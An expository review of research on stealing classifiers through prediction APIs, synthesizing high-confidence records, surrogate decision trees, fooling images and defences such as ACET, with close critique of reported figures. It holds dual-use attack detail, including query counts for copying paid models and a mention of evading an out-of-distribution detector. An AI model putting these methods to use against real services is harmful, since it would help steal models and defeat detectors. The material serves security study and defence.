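In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied this method to models with many features. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown parameters, so d + 1 suitable answers give a solvable set of linear equations. The researchers trained such a model on each of their two-class datasets and recovered it from random inputs, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the targets on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The researchers chose all the inputs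 in advance, so the attack needed neither a starting set nor a confidence filter.

For more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, but an attacker can solve them numerically. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on census records with five classes. They copied a multiclass logistic regression with 530 parameters perfectly using 530 queries. They also copied a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 parameters. The copy agreed with the original on 98.2 percent of test records when they used half as many queries as parameters, and on 99.96 percent when they used five times as many (11,125 queries).

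Copying Google's purchase model first could have taken far fewer queries than searching it directly. If the model had been a multiclass logistic regression, its 600 features and 100 classes would have given it 60,100 parameters. At one query per parameter, a copy would have taken about 1 percent of the 4.7 million queries that Shokri and colleagues used to make their 30,000 records. The attacker could then have searched the copy for confident records without querying Google's model again. However, nobody outside Google knew the model's type, and a more complex model would have been harder to copy.

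An earlier attack by Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructs a recognizable face by searching for the image to which a face-recognition model gives the highest probability for a given person. This is a confidence search without a threshold. On a model that recognizes 40 people, it takes about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the model, then ran the search on the copy. The resulting faces looked the same as those obtained from the original. Making the copy takes about as many queries as searching the original for two faces, so it saves queries when reconstructing three or more.

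### Active learning from labels alone

If a service returns only labels, the attacker can't solve equations or apply a confidence threshold. Tramèr and colleagues tested three ways of training a surrogate from labels alone. The first uses uniformly random queries, and the second searches along lines for the target's boundary. The third, adaptive retraining, uses uncertainty sampling in rounds. In the first round, it queries uniformly random inputs and trains a surrogate on the answers. In each later round, it queries inputs near the surrogate's boundary.

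| Type of target model | Most effective method | Average number of queries | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | Adaptive retraining | 827 | Over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | Adaptive retraining | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | Adaptive retraining | 2,050 | Over 99% |
| Neural network | Little difference between the three | 108,200 | 99.2% on test records, 98.2% on random inputs |

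Choosing queries near the surrogate's boundary helped with the simpler models but made little difference for neural networks. Tramèr and colleagues had expected neural networks to be harder to copy because they have curved boundaries and more parameters. They suggest that adaptive retraining might do better with more queries, but that the attack might then be no cheaper than paying to use the service normally.

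On multiclass logistic regression, the surrogates made fewer mistakes on test records than on random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues infer that real records tend to lie far from the boundary, which makes the gap left by confident points less serious for some attackers. If only 5 percent of real records fell in the gap in the one-feature example, a surrogate that labelled everything outside the gap correctly would agree with the target on at least 95 percent of real records, wherever in the gap it put the boundary. That may be enough for someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service, but making adversarial examples or finding a spam message that just gets past a filter requires knowing the boundary more exactly.

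Chandrasekaran and colleagues also worked with labels only. For linear two-class models, their algorithm keeps track of all the boundaries consistent with the answers so far and constructs the next input to rule out as many as possible. On images of digits with 64 features, it found the boundary almost exactly in 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's price at the time. Another algorithm still succeeded when they had the target flip 40 percent of its labels at random, using about 36,500 queries. A model that always answers is therefore a useful labeller even when many of its answers are wrong, provided the errors are random and the correct label remains more likely.

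For support vector machines with curved boundaries, they changed how adaptive retraining finds uncertain inputs. Their version trains a first surrogate on uniformly random inputs. It then repeatedly generates a batch of random candidates, sends only the one closest to the surrogate's boundary, and retrains. They compared it with Tramèr and colleagues' method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Queries, Tramèr and colleagues' method | Accuracy | Queries, new method | Accuracy |
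|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (census) | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the result as an improvement of 5 to 224 times with comparable accuracy. However, accuracy was three to four percentage points lower on three of the four datasets. On the mushroom dataset, the error rate rose from 1.5 to 5.5 percent, so part of the reduction in queries may come from stopping at a less accurate copy. On the fourth dataset, census, the new method used fewer queries and was more accurate.

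Active learning did much worse on some decision trees. Using only labels, it took about 244,000 queries to copy the tree for the census data, compared with 18,000 for an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that used extra details in the service's answers. For the tree for a steak survey, it took only 1,334, compared with 5,205. The advantage of active learning depends on the kind of model and the data.

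Neither group tested a confidence filter on the starting set. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that some algorithms need labelled data to start, and that generating it at random may harm their performance. Choosing the first points differently might therefore help, but this doesn't show that choosing confident points would.

### Public images and text as the pool

Uniformly random inputs are a poor start for large image models because a random picture is just noise. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, instead used public data: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for image models, and Wikipedia for text models. They discarded any existing labels. This data did not have to resemble the target's private training data.

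The attack, called ActiveThief in the published version, begins with a random subset of the pool. The target labels these inputs, and the attacker trains a surrogate on the target's outputs. The surrogate then labels the whole pool, and a selection rule uses the surrogate's outputs to choose the next batch of queries. One rule picks images that the surrogate would label differently after a very small alteration. Pal and colleagues also combine existing rules into an "ensemble strategy".

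*ActiveThief* (2020) measures agreement, the share of held-out inputs to which the target and the surrogate give the same label. With 30,000 queries, or 30 percent of the public data, agreement was on average 4.7 times as high for images and 2.1 times as high for text as with uniformly random inputs. The paper reports that querying 10 to 30 percent of the public samples is enough to copy a variety of image and text classifiers.

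We can't tell from the headline figures how much of this gain comes from active learning, because the attack differs from the random baseline both in using real photographs or text and in selecting among them. A fairer test of selection would compare it with random choices from the same pool. The ratio also depends on how low the baseline is. If random noise gave 15 percent agreement, for instance, a result 4.7 times as high would be only about 70 percent.

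*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues more generally that the success of extraction attacks and the improvements from active learning mostly reflect the data the attacker already has. On this view, researchers should pay more attention to attackers with no data, or with at most 5 percent of it. An attacker who has to invent records and filter them by confidence is in that position, so the results with ImageNet and Wikipedia give little idea of how well that attacker would do.

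In Pal and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker saw only the predicted class for each input, so it could not apply a threshold to the target's confidence. The starting set was therefore also random, but it was drawn from real photographs or articles.

Newer attacks still use active learning, but with different aims. *ALDEN* (2026) uses it to extract private data from systems that look up documents before generating an answer. Most of the classifier attacks in its review of active learning date from 2018 to 2020. The paper gives no figures on whether confident points are a good starting set for copying a classifier.

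### When a confident start might help

Since none of these attacks starts from confident points, their results don't show whether such a start is better or worse than a random or diverse one. The query counts suggest that it would often be worse. The purchase search took 156 queries per record, so finding 100 starting points would take 15,600 queries. Adaptive retraining copied Tramèr and colleagues' linear two-class models with an average of 827 queries in total. The purchase model was much more complex, with 100 classes, but the same 15,600 queries could have labeled 15,600 random records.

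A confidence search is most useful for finding a class that random inputs almost never hit. Suppose the target assigns a class to only one in 10,000 possible inputs. A starting set of 100 random points would miss the class 99 percent of the time. A surrogate trained on a set that missed it would not include the class, and uncertainty sampling would concentrate on the boundaries between the other classes. A hill climb towards higher confidence in the missing class might find it, because the probability vector has an entry for every class, even when that entry is small. The attacker would need only a few successful runs, and could then use halving to find the class's boundary.

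The search could also stop earlier here than when building a shadow dataset. The attacker has a record with the right label as soon as the missing class has the highest probability, and raising that probability to 0.9 only moves the record further from the boundary. Once the surrogate includes every class, the attacker can search in the opposite direction, accepting changes that bring the target's top two probabilities closer together.

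This would help more with some rare classes than with others. Shokri and colleagues' search did worst on classes with few training records, where the target model's confidence stayed low. The search has a better chance with a class that occupies a small part of the input space but has many training records.

A fair test would allow the same total number of queries for every kind of starting set, including queries on rejected candidates. It should also use those rejected candidates for training when the starting set consists of confident points, since the attacker already has the classifier's outputs for them.

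## A 70 percent threshold used to explain a model

A researcher can also explain a classifier by training a copy of it that people can read. A decision tree is a common choice because it tests one feature at a time, such as whether a patient's glucose is above a certain level, and anyone can follow the tests to the prediction. In *Interpretability of Blackbox ML Models through Dataview Extraction and Shadow Model creation*, Patir, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained such trees on records that a neural network classified with at least 70 percent confidence. They generated 10,000 of these records per class with a version of Shokri and colleagues' search. They call the tree a shadow model, but it is a surrogate, since its purpose is to reproduce the network's predictions.

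Patir and colleagues argue that these records suit the purpose better than the network's own training data. A network learns only a "data view" of its training data, which they define as the records it classifies correctly. An invented record has no correct class, so they use high confidence as the criterion instead.

### The simplified search

Like Shokri and colleagues' algorithm, the search starts from a random record and changes k features at a time. It stops changing a record when the network's confidence in the wanted class reaches 0.7. But it lowers k after every rejection instead of after a series of them, and it keeps every record that passes, without a random draw. When there are no features left to change, it discards the record and starts from a new one. Patir and colleagues call the method hill climbing, but they don't mention returning to the best earlier record when a change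 lowers the confidence.

They write that the search produces records whose probability vectors have the least entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. But the search stops at the first record that passes the threshold. With two classes, the vector (0.7, 0.3) has an entropy of 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, so some kept records may be quite near the decision boundary.

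### Fidelity with synthesized and original data

Patir and colleagues measure how well a tree copies the network by its fidelity, the share of records on which the two predict the same class. A tree with perfect fidelity can still have low accuracy, which compares predictions with the true classes, because it repeats all of the network's mistakes.

For each dataset, they compared a tree trained on the synthesized records with one trained on the network's original training data. All figures are percentages.

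| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Fidelity, original data | Fidelity, synthesized records | Accuracy, synthesized records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 7 classes | 95.23 | 95.23 | 95.23 | 90.47 |
| Diabetes | 69.48 | 72.72 | 84.41 | 71.42 |
| Mobile phone prices | 94 | 84.75 | 92.25 | 90.25 |
| Income (census) | 84.24 | 83.49 | 98.66 | 74.5 |
| Purchases, 20 products, 5 classes | 95.31 | 90.94 | 93.96 | 93.65 |
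| Purchases, 30 products, 2 classes | 96.35 | 95.36 | 85.17 | 93.70 |

The synthesized records gave higher fidelity on four datasets and the same fidelity on the animals dataset. Fidelity was about ten points lower on the purchases dataset with 30 products. Patir and colleagues suggest that the larger number of features may explain the drop.

The comparison doesn't show that the confidence threshold caused the gains. The diabetes dataset has 768 records, whereas the search supplied 20,000, all labelled by the network. Patir and colleagues don't say whether the tree trained on the dataset learned the network's predictions or the true classes. If it learned the true classes, it was at a disadvantage, because the network got about three in ten patients wrong. A fairer comparison would include a third tree, trained on 20,000 random records labelled by the network, with no threshold.

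### The records used to measure fidelity

Measured fidelity depends on which records are used to compare the two models. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines fidelity as agreement on test inputs and reports an average of about 92 percent for its trees. Patir and colleagues define it over the "total number of records" but don't specify which records.

The diabetes percentages probably come from real patients held back for testing, because each matches a whole number of patients out of 154, which is a fifth of the dataset. The phone percentages similarly fit a test set of 400. On these two datasets, the synthesized records raised agreement from 112 to 130 patients and from 339 to 369 phones, which is the best evidence for the method.

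The income figures can't all come from the same records. If the tree and the network agreed on 98.66 percent of a test set, their accuracies on it could differ by at most 1.34 points, but the reported accuracies differ by almost ten. If both accuracies are correct and come from one test set, the two models agreed on at most 90.26 percent of it, and possibly less than the 83.49 percent of the tree trained on original data.

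The figures for purchases with 30 products are also inconsistent, but here the reported agreement is too low. The network was wrong on 3.65 percent of the test records and the tree on 6.30 percent, so both must have been right, and so agreed, on at least 90.05 percent of them, but the reported figure is 85.17 percent. The models' accuracies would allow agreement of up to 97.35 percent, so the one dataset on which the synthesized records seem to do worse may not be an exception. Either Patir and colleagues measured fidelity on other records or the table contains errors.

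Other work shows that the choice of records can matter. In *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*, Unceta, Palacios and colleagues (2019) compared copies with their targets on ten million uniformly random points. They also tested copies trained on those points against the original data. For a dataset of liver patients, the disagreement was 8 percent on the random points but 38.5 percent on the original records. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found a similar difference for models that predict house prices. A linear surrogate captured about 65 percent of the variation in a neural network's predictions for the middle 80 percent of incomes, but 29 percent for the lowest tenth.

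Agreement on every possible input would avoid the problem but is hard to verify. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that even checking whether one decision tree always agrees with an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### How high to set the threshold

Patir and colleagues reason that a high threshold limits the sample to records the network classifies with very high confidence, so the tree would underfit, while a low threshold admits records that carry no valuable information about how the network classifies. They did not test this. Their experiments vary the number of records, features and classes, and the method of generating records, but always use a threshold of 70 percent.

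An example with one feature shows how a threshold can affect a tree. Suppose the feature x lies between 0 and 1, and the network predicts class 0 below x = 0.6 and class 1 above it. If p is the network's probability for class 1, then log(p/(1 − p)) equals 40(x − 0.6) below 0.6 and 10(x − 0.6) above, so the network's confidence changes faster below the boundary. The researcher draws records uniformly and keeps a large number that pass the threshold. The tree then splits midway between the closest kept records of different classes.

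| Threshold | Class 0 records kept up to | Class 1 records kept from | Tree splits at | Fidelity on kept records | Fidelity on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | none | no split | 100% | 60% |

On the kept records, fidelity is perfect at every threshold, even for a tree that always predicts class 0, so measuring fidelity only on confident records would miss the error completely. At a threshold of 0.99, a search for class 1 would never succeed, because the network's confidence in that class never exceeds 0.982.

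The example supports Patir and colleagues' worry about high thresholds but not their worry about low ones. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every record here, and the tree finds the boundary exactly, because the network's labels for low-confidence records are as valid as any others when the goal is to copy the network.

Their better argument for a threshold is that leaving out records near the boundary allows a simpler tree. If a network predicts diabetes whenever the sum of two scaled features exceeds 1, the boundary is a slanted line. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase, and each extra step makes the tree harder to read. Without the records near the line, a few steps may be enough. The researcher then gets a shorter explanation that is less reliable for borderline patients.

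Arora (2021) chose records differently in *Explainability of black box deep learning models and bias detection*, a thesis from the same institute supervised by one of Patir's co-authors. Arora warns that randomly created records may not produce a good surrogate, and instead trains a classifier to identify records that are good for explaining the target model. Arora then trains the surrogate only on those records.

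### More features and more classes

Patir and colleagues varied the number of products in the purchase data, using two classes, 1,000 synthesized records and the same 70 percent threshold:

| Features | Possible records | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 |
| 20 | about a million | 85.01 |
| 30 | about a billion | 81.11 |
| 40 | about 10¹² | 75.91 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 67.58 |
| 75 | about 4 × 10²² | 52.13 |

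With two classes, random guessing would agree with the network half the time, so the tree for 75 features is nearly useless. Patir and colleagues suggest that the search may vary unimportant features more than important ones. The fixed number of records may also contribute. With ten features, 1,000 records can cover much of the input space, so the tree hardly has to generalize, but with 20 features they cover at most a thousandth of the space.

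More records might not help much, though. In the main comparison, the tree for 30 products had 10,000 records per class, yet its fidelity was only four points higher than in this test. The algorithm in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead actively samples new training points for the tree to avoid overfitting.

Adding classes had the opposite effect. With 15 features, fidelity rose from 93.28 with two classes to 99.01 with five, 99.47 with ten and 99.73 with 15. Patir and colleagues explain that a network with more classes leaks at least as much information. That could explain why fidelity doesn't fall, but not why it rises, since more classes normally mean more boundaries to copy and more ways for the copy to differ from the network.

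One possible reason is that the search produced 1,000 records for each class. The tree for 15 classes would then have had 15,000 training records, compared with 2,000 for two classes, and only 32,768 records are possible with 15 yes/no features. Another possible reason is that fidelity was measured on synthesized records. Many of the test records would then have been identical or very similar to training records, and all of them would have been ones the network classified with high confidence.

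### A generator that needs the network's gradients

Because the search takes a lot of computation when there are many features, Patir and colleagues also tried a method based on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a standard GAN, a generator network turns random noise into artificial examples, and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. They replaced the second network with the classifier they wanted to explain, and trained one generator per class to produce records that the classifier assigns to that class with a probability of 0.99.

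They train the generator by passing the error back through the classifier's layers. This requires the classifier's gradients, so the method doesn't work with black-box access, which is what their paper is about.

The generator took 0.00004 seconds per income record, compared with 0.03 for the search. Patir and colleagues write that it gave better fidelity, but in their results it only matched the search on the animal dataset and did worse on the other five, with 62.74 percent on phone prices compared with 92.25. It did better only in the test with more features, where it stayed at about 72 percent with 50 and 75 features. They attribute its poor results partly to its records varying too little in confidence. This fits the concern about high thresholds, but the generator differs from the search in too many other ways to test the effect of the threshold.

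### Explanations from points near the boundary

Many later methods explain a single prediction instead of the whole model. LIME, a well-known early example, makes random changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for the altered versions. If the input is far from the decision boundary, nearly all the altered versions may get the same label, and the linear model then shows little about what would change that label.

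In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) deliberately construct points on both sides of the boundary:

1. Create 150 neighbours of the input by adding small random changes.
2. Alter each neighbour just enough to change its predicted class.
3. Alter the result just enough to change the class back. The points from steps 2 and 3 form a pair on either side of the boundary.
4. Train a logistic regression on all the pairs and use its coefficients as the explanation.

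Most of these points would fail a 70 percent threshold if the classifier's confidence changes gradually at the boundary.

Khadka and colleagues measured fidelity by how well the linear model's probabilities matched the classifier's on separate points in the neighbourhood, where 1 is a perfect match. Over 18 combinations of dataset and classifier, the best variant averaged 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best of three other methods. However, they evaluated each of the other methods on points from that method's own neighbourhood. A linear model usually fits a small region better than a large one, so some of the difference may come from easier evaluation points.

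Three of the four variants use the classifier's gradients. The fourth only needs to query the classifier. It averaged 0.831 and scored higher than LIME and the other three methods in 12 of the 18 cases. Khadka and colleagues report that it takes two to four seconds per explanation, but they don't say how many queries it makes.

Points near the boundary suit a patient who wants to know what would have changed the network's prediction, while confident records are more useful to a doctor who wants to know which features the network associates with diabetes. In Patir and colleagues' diabetes tree, for example, glucose was at the top, and the most important features were the same as the network's: glucose, blood pressure, insulin and age. The tree could get these right even if its splits were slightly off, but the answer to the patient's question depends on exactly where the splits are.

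A tree that has to reproduce all of a network's predictions needs training points from across the input space. Unceta and colleagues compared several ways of choosing points for copying a classifier from its labels alone. Points near the boundary worked well for logistic regression, which only has to place a straight boundary. Uniformly random points worked best for decision trees, possibly because a tree needs at least one example in every region it has to label. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) trains the copy on each point's estimated distance to the boundary, so even distant points help locate it, but estimating the distances takes additional queries.

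## Image classifiers that are confident about meaningless inputs

A surrogate can learn from unrealistic records, but a shadow dataset is supposed to resemble the target model's training data. It is easiest to check whether high-confidence inputs resemble that data when they are images, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a baseball. Shokri and colleagues worried that a search over high-resolution images might never reach high confidence, but other researchers found that such searches often do, with images that look like static or abstract patterns.

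### Evolving images for a digit network and an ImageNet network

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced the term "fooling images" for pictures that people cannot recognize but a network classifies with high confidence. They searched for such images using two networks. LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, had an error rate of 0.94 percent. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, had an error rate of 42.6 percent.

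Their search is an evolutionary algorithm that uses the network's confidence as its score. It keeps an archive with the best image so far for each class and repeats three steps:

1. Pick an archived image at random and make random changes to it.
2. Send the new image to the network and read the probability vector.
3. Compare the new image with the archived one for every class, and replace the archived image wherever the new one has a higher confidence.

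One query can therefore improve the results for several classes, whereas each run of Shokri and colleagues' algorithm works on a single class. The search needs only the network's outputs, so it would also work with black-box access.

Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, the search starts from random noise and changes each pixel value independently. A digit image has 784 values and an ImageNet image has 196,608. In the indirect encoding, the search changes a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One change to the network can alter the whole picture, and the pictures tend to be symmetrical or repetitive. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognizable pictures on the website PicBreeder, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped their search would produce recognizable pictures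 too.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images that the classifier confidently labeled as digits looked nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the direct encoding failed to produce high-confidence images for many classes, but it reached at least 99 percent confidence for 45 classes. Its median confidence would still have passed the 0.2 threshold from the purchase experiment. The CPPN images had a median confidence similar to that of natural photographs.

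Many of the CPPN images contained something typical of their class. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had orange on blue. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and can leave out the rest of what a typical image contains. Such images can help researchers learn which features the network relies on, but they are poor substitutes for photographs.

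Some of the images also depended on the particular network. Nguyen and colleagues gave images evolved on one ImageNet network to another that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network chose the same class for 64 percent of the images, but both networks had at least 99 percent confidence in that class for only 6 percent of them. Averaging the confidence of three different networks made the search harder, but it still found images with an average confidence of at least 90 percent for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

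### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues added a "none of these" class and filled it with fooling images made with CPPNs. They then trained a new network and repeated the search.

Retraining on fooling images did not protect the digit networks. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the process for 15 rounds, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still found unrecognizable images that the networks classified with 99.99 percent confidence. On ImageNet, however, one round with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. The researchers suspect that a network can distinguish CPPN images from natural photographs more easily than from digits.

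The new ImageNet network seems to have learned what CPPN images look like in general. It put 45 of 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class, although it had not seen any like them in training. Its lower confidence is therefore evidence only that it resists CPPN images. An attacker who used a different encoding might still succeed.

### Why ReLU networks become confident far from their training data

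Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the region a classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the region its training examples occupy. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that, for a common type of network, confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction. The argument has five steps:

1. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns max(0, t), so it leaves a positive input t unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. While no unit switches between these two states, each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
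2. A network has finitely many units, so they can have only finitely many combinations of states. These divide the input space into finitely many regions. Each region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
3. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't return to one it has left, so it must eventually stay in a single region.
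4. In this last region, the score of class k is s_k·α + a_k, where s_k and a_k are constants. The class with the largest s_k eventually takes the lead, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
5. The network turns the scores f_k into probabilities with the softmax formula, p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r). The ratio of two probabilities is therefore e raised to the difference between their scores. As the lead grows, the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

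For example, suppose a network has two features, two classes and the scores

f₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and f₂ = max(0, 2 − x₁).

The table follows the ray through x = (1, 0.5).

| α | Input | f₁ | f₂ | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 5 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 8 | (8, 4) | 11 | 0 | 0.99998 |

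The ray stays in one region from α = 2 onwards, where class 1's lead grows as 1.5α − 1. If all the training records had features between 0 and 1, the network would be most confident about inputs unlike any it was trained on.

The theorem is that for almost every x and every ε > 0, some α gives the input αx a confidence of at least 1 − ε. "Almost every" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest s_k. The theorem holds if no region has two classes whose scores depend on the features in exactly the same way. The example breaks this condition in one region. On the ray through (1, −1), both scores are 0 from α = 2 onwards, so the confidence stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues consider such a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

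Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a larger α cancels out the division. Other types of classifier can behave differently. For example, a radial basis function network gives every class nearly the same probability far from all the training points, because its scores depend on the distance to those points and fade to zero as it grows.

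The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly cover valid images. It could apply to the cancer centre's service if the service used a ReLU network and accepted any number as a blood value. An attacker could then pass almost any threshold by multiplying the values in a record by a large enough number, although the record would then describe an impossible patient.

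Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a digit network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. After they moved the multiplied images back into the valid pixel range, an ordinary network on each of four datasets still had a confidence above 95 percent for at least 98.7 percent of them.

### Training for low confidence on noise

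As a remedy, Hein and colleagues add noise images to the training data and penalize high confidence on them. These images are made of random or scrambled pixels, slightly blurred, and make up half of each training batch. In a stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), they first alter each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then penalize the confidence on the altered image.

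The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Altered noise" is noise that Hein and colleagues changed in this way to raise each network's confidence.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 (different classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Altered noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

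With ten classes, 0.100 is the lowest possible confidence. Adding plain noise to the training data lowered confidence on noise images to this level, but a short search near those images brought it almost back to 1. ACET prevented this increase without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. Neither method reduced confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, average confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.327 with added noise and to 0.263 with ACET.

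The results for altered noise may overstate how well ACET protects a network, because an attacker can change pixels by more than 0.3. When Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of noise images and moved them back into the valid range, ACET networks were over 95 percent confident about 3.4 percent of the resulting images on CIFAR-10 and 50.2 percent on SVHN. ACET makes these images harder to find but does not eliminate them.

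### Confidently classified counterfeits

Suhail, Khaparde and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, train a generator to produce images that a classifier labels confidently even though they differ greatly from its training data. In the first version of the paper, by Suhail and Sethi (2025), the generator receives random numbers and a class, and is trained with four penalties. Two push the classifier's output towards a probability of 1 for the chosen class, and the other two discourage the generator from making images with similar features.

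Like Patir and colleagues' generator, this one normally needs the classifier's gradients, so black-box access is not enough.

None of the penalties measures how far an image is from the training data. The last two make the counterfeits differ from one another, but not necessarily from real images. The generator isn't trained to produce realistic images either, because it learns only from the classifier's responses.

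Suhail and Sethi tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional classifier for each dataset. They show example images for every class with their confidence values, and describe the classifiers as "near perfectly confident". The examples show that such images exist, but the paper gives no average confidence, success rate for the generator or measured distance from the training images.

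### Tests on later networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) report more informative figures in *SPOOF*. They repeated Nguyen and colleagues' searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF, which starts from a black image and changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, keeping each change only if the confidence in the chosen class rises. The method closely resembles Shokri and colleagues' algorithm with one feature changed per query, and it also works with black-box access.

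The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes with 50,000 queries per class.

| Network | Direct encoding | CPPN encoding | SPOOF | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.91% | 99.15% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.51% | 81.82% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.49% | 92.41% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The direct encoding's poor result on AlexNet in 2014 was largely due to the small query budget. Gupta and colleagues reached a median confidence of 25.89 percent with about 8,000 queries per class, close to the original figure, and 99.91 percent with 50,000.

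SPOOF failed to reach high confidence for some classes on AlexNet and ResNet-50. The medians do not show these failures, but its mean confidence was only 75 percent on AlexNet and 80 percent on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.4 percent, although Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover this network because its attention layers are not piecewise linear. A network that is not piecewise linear can therefore still be confident about meaningless inputs.

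SPOOF took 13,700 queries per image to reach a median confidence of 95 percent on ViT-B/16. That is almost 90 times the average for a purchase record, where the confidence threshold was only 20 percent. Shokri and colleagues were therefore right to expect that searching for images would take many queries, but an attacker able to make that many would have succeeded on this network for nearly every class.

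Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. SPOOF still reached a median confidence of at least 97 percent on all three networks, though it used three times as many queries as before. The CPPN search reached a median of 84 percent on the retrained AlexNet, compared with 11.7 percent in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network.

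In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) starts from real images instead of noise and uses the network's gradients to move each image at least a set distance from the original while preserving its label. On CIFAR-10, the attacked networks kept a confidence of about 1.0 even as objects turned into coloured noise. Another network, which Borji used as a rough stand-in for human viewers, still recognized 48.5 percent of the images at the largest distance, so many of them kept some trace of the original object. A test with five people also found a gap between human and network accuracy.

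These two papers show that the problem persisted after AlexNet, but the networks tested are not recent designs. ViT-B/16, the newest that Gupta and colleagues tested, dates from 2020. These results do not show how the largest current vision models respond to such searches.

### What a higher threshold selects

A stricter threshold can still let unrealistic images through. Hein and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of real CIFAR-10 test images passed. On the ordinary network, 81.8 percent of noise images also passed, before any search. On the digit network, almost no noise passed at first. After they altered the noise to raise the classifier's confidence, practically all of it passed on both networks.

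On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen image of altered noise had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen real image about 96 percent of the time, so raising the threshold further would reject most of the real images before most of the noise. A search that is still increasing the confidence can also continue until it meets the new threshold, so a higher final confidence may only reflect more queries.

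Borji found the same weakness in software meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the altered images. A detector that compared an image's internal features with those of real images flagged all of them until Borji adapted the attack to evade it. An attacker checking their own images this way would need access to those features and to real images.

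To get realistic images, an attacker needs another source of information about what real images look like. They could use it to choose better proposals, or to restrict the search to images that a generator trained on real photographs can produce.

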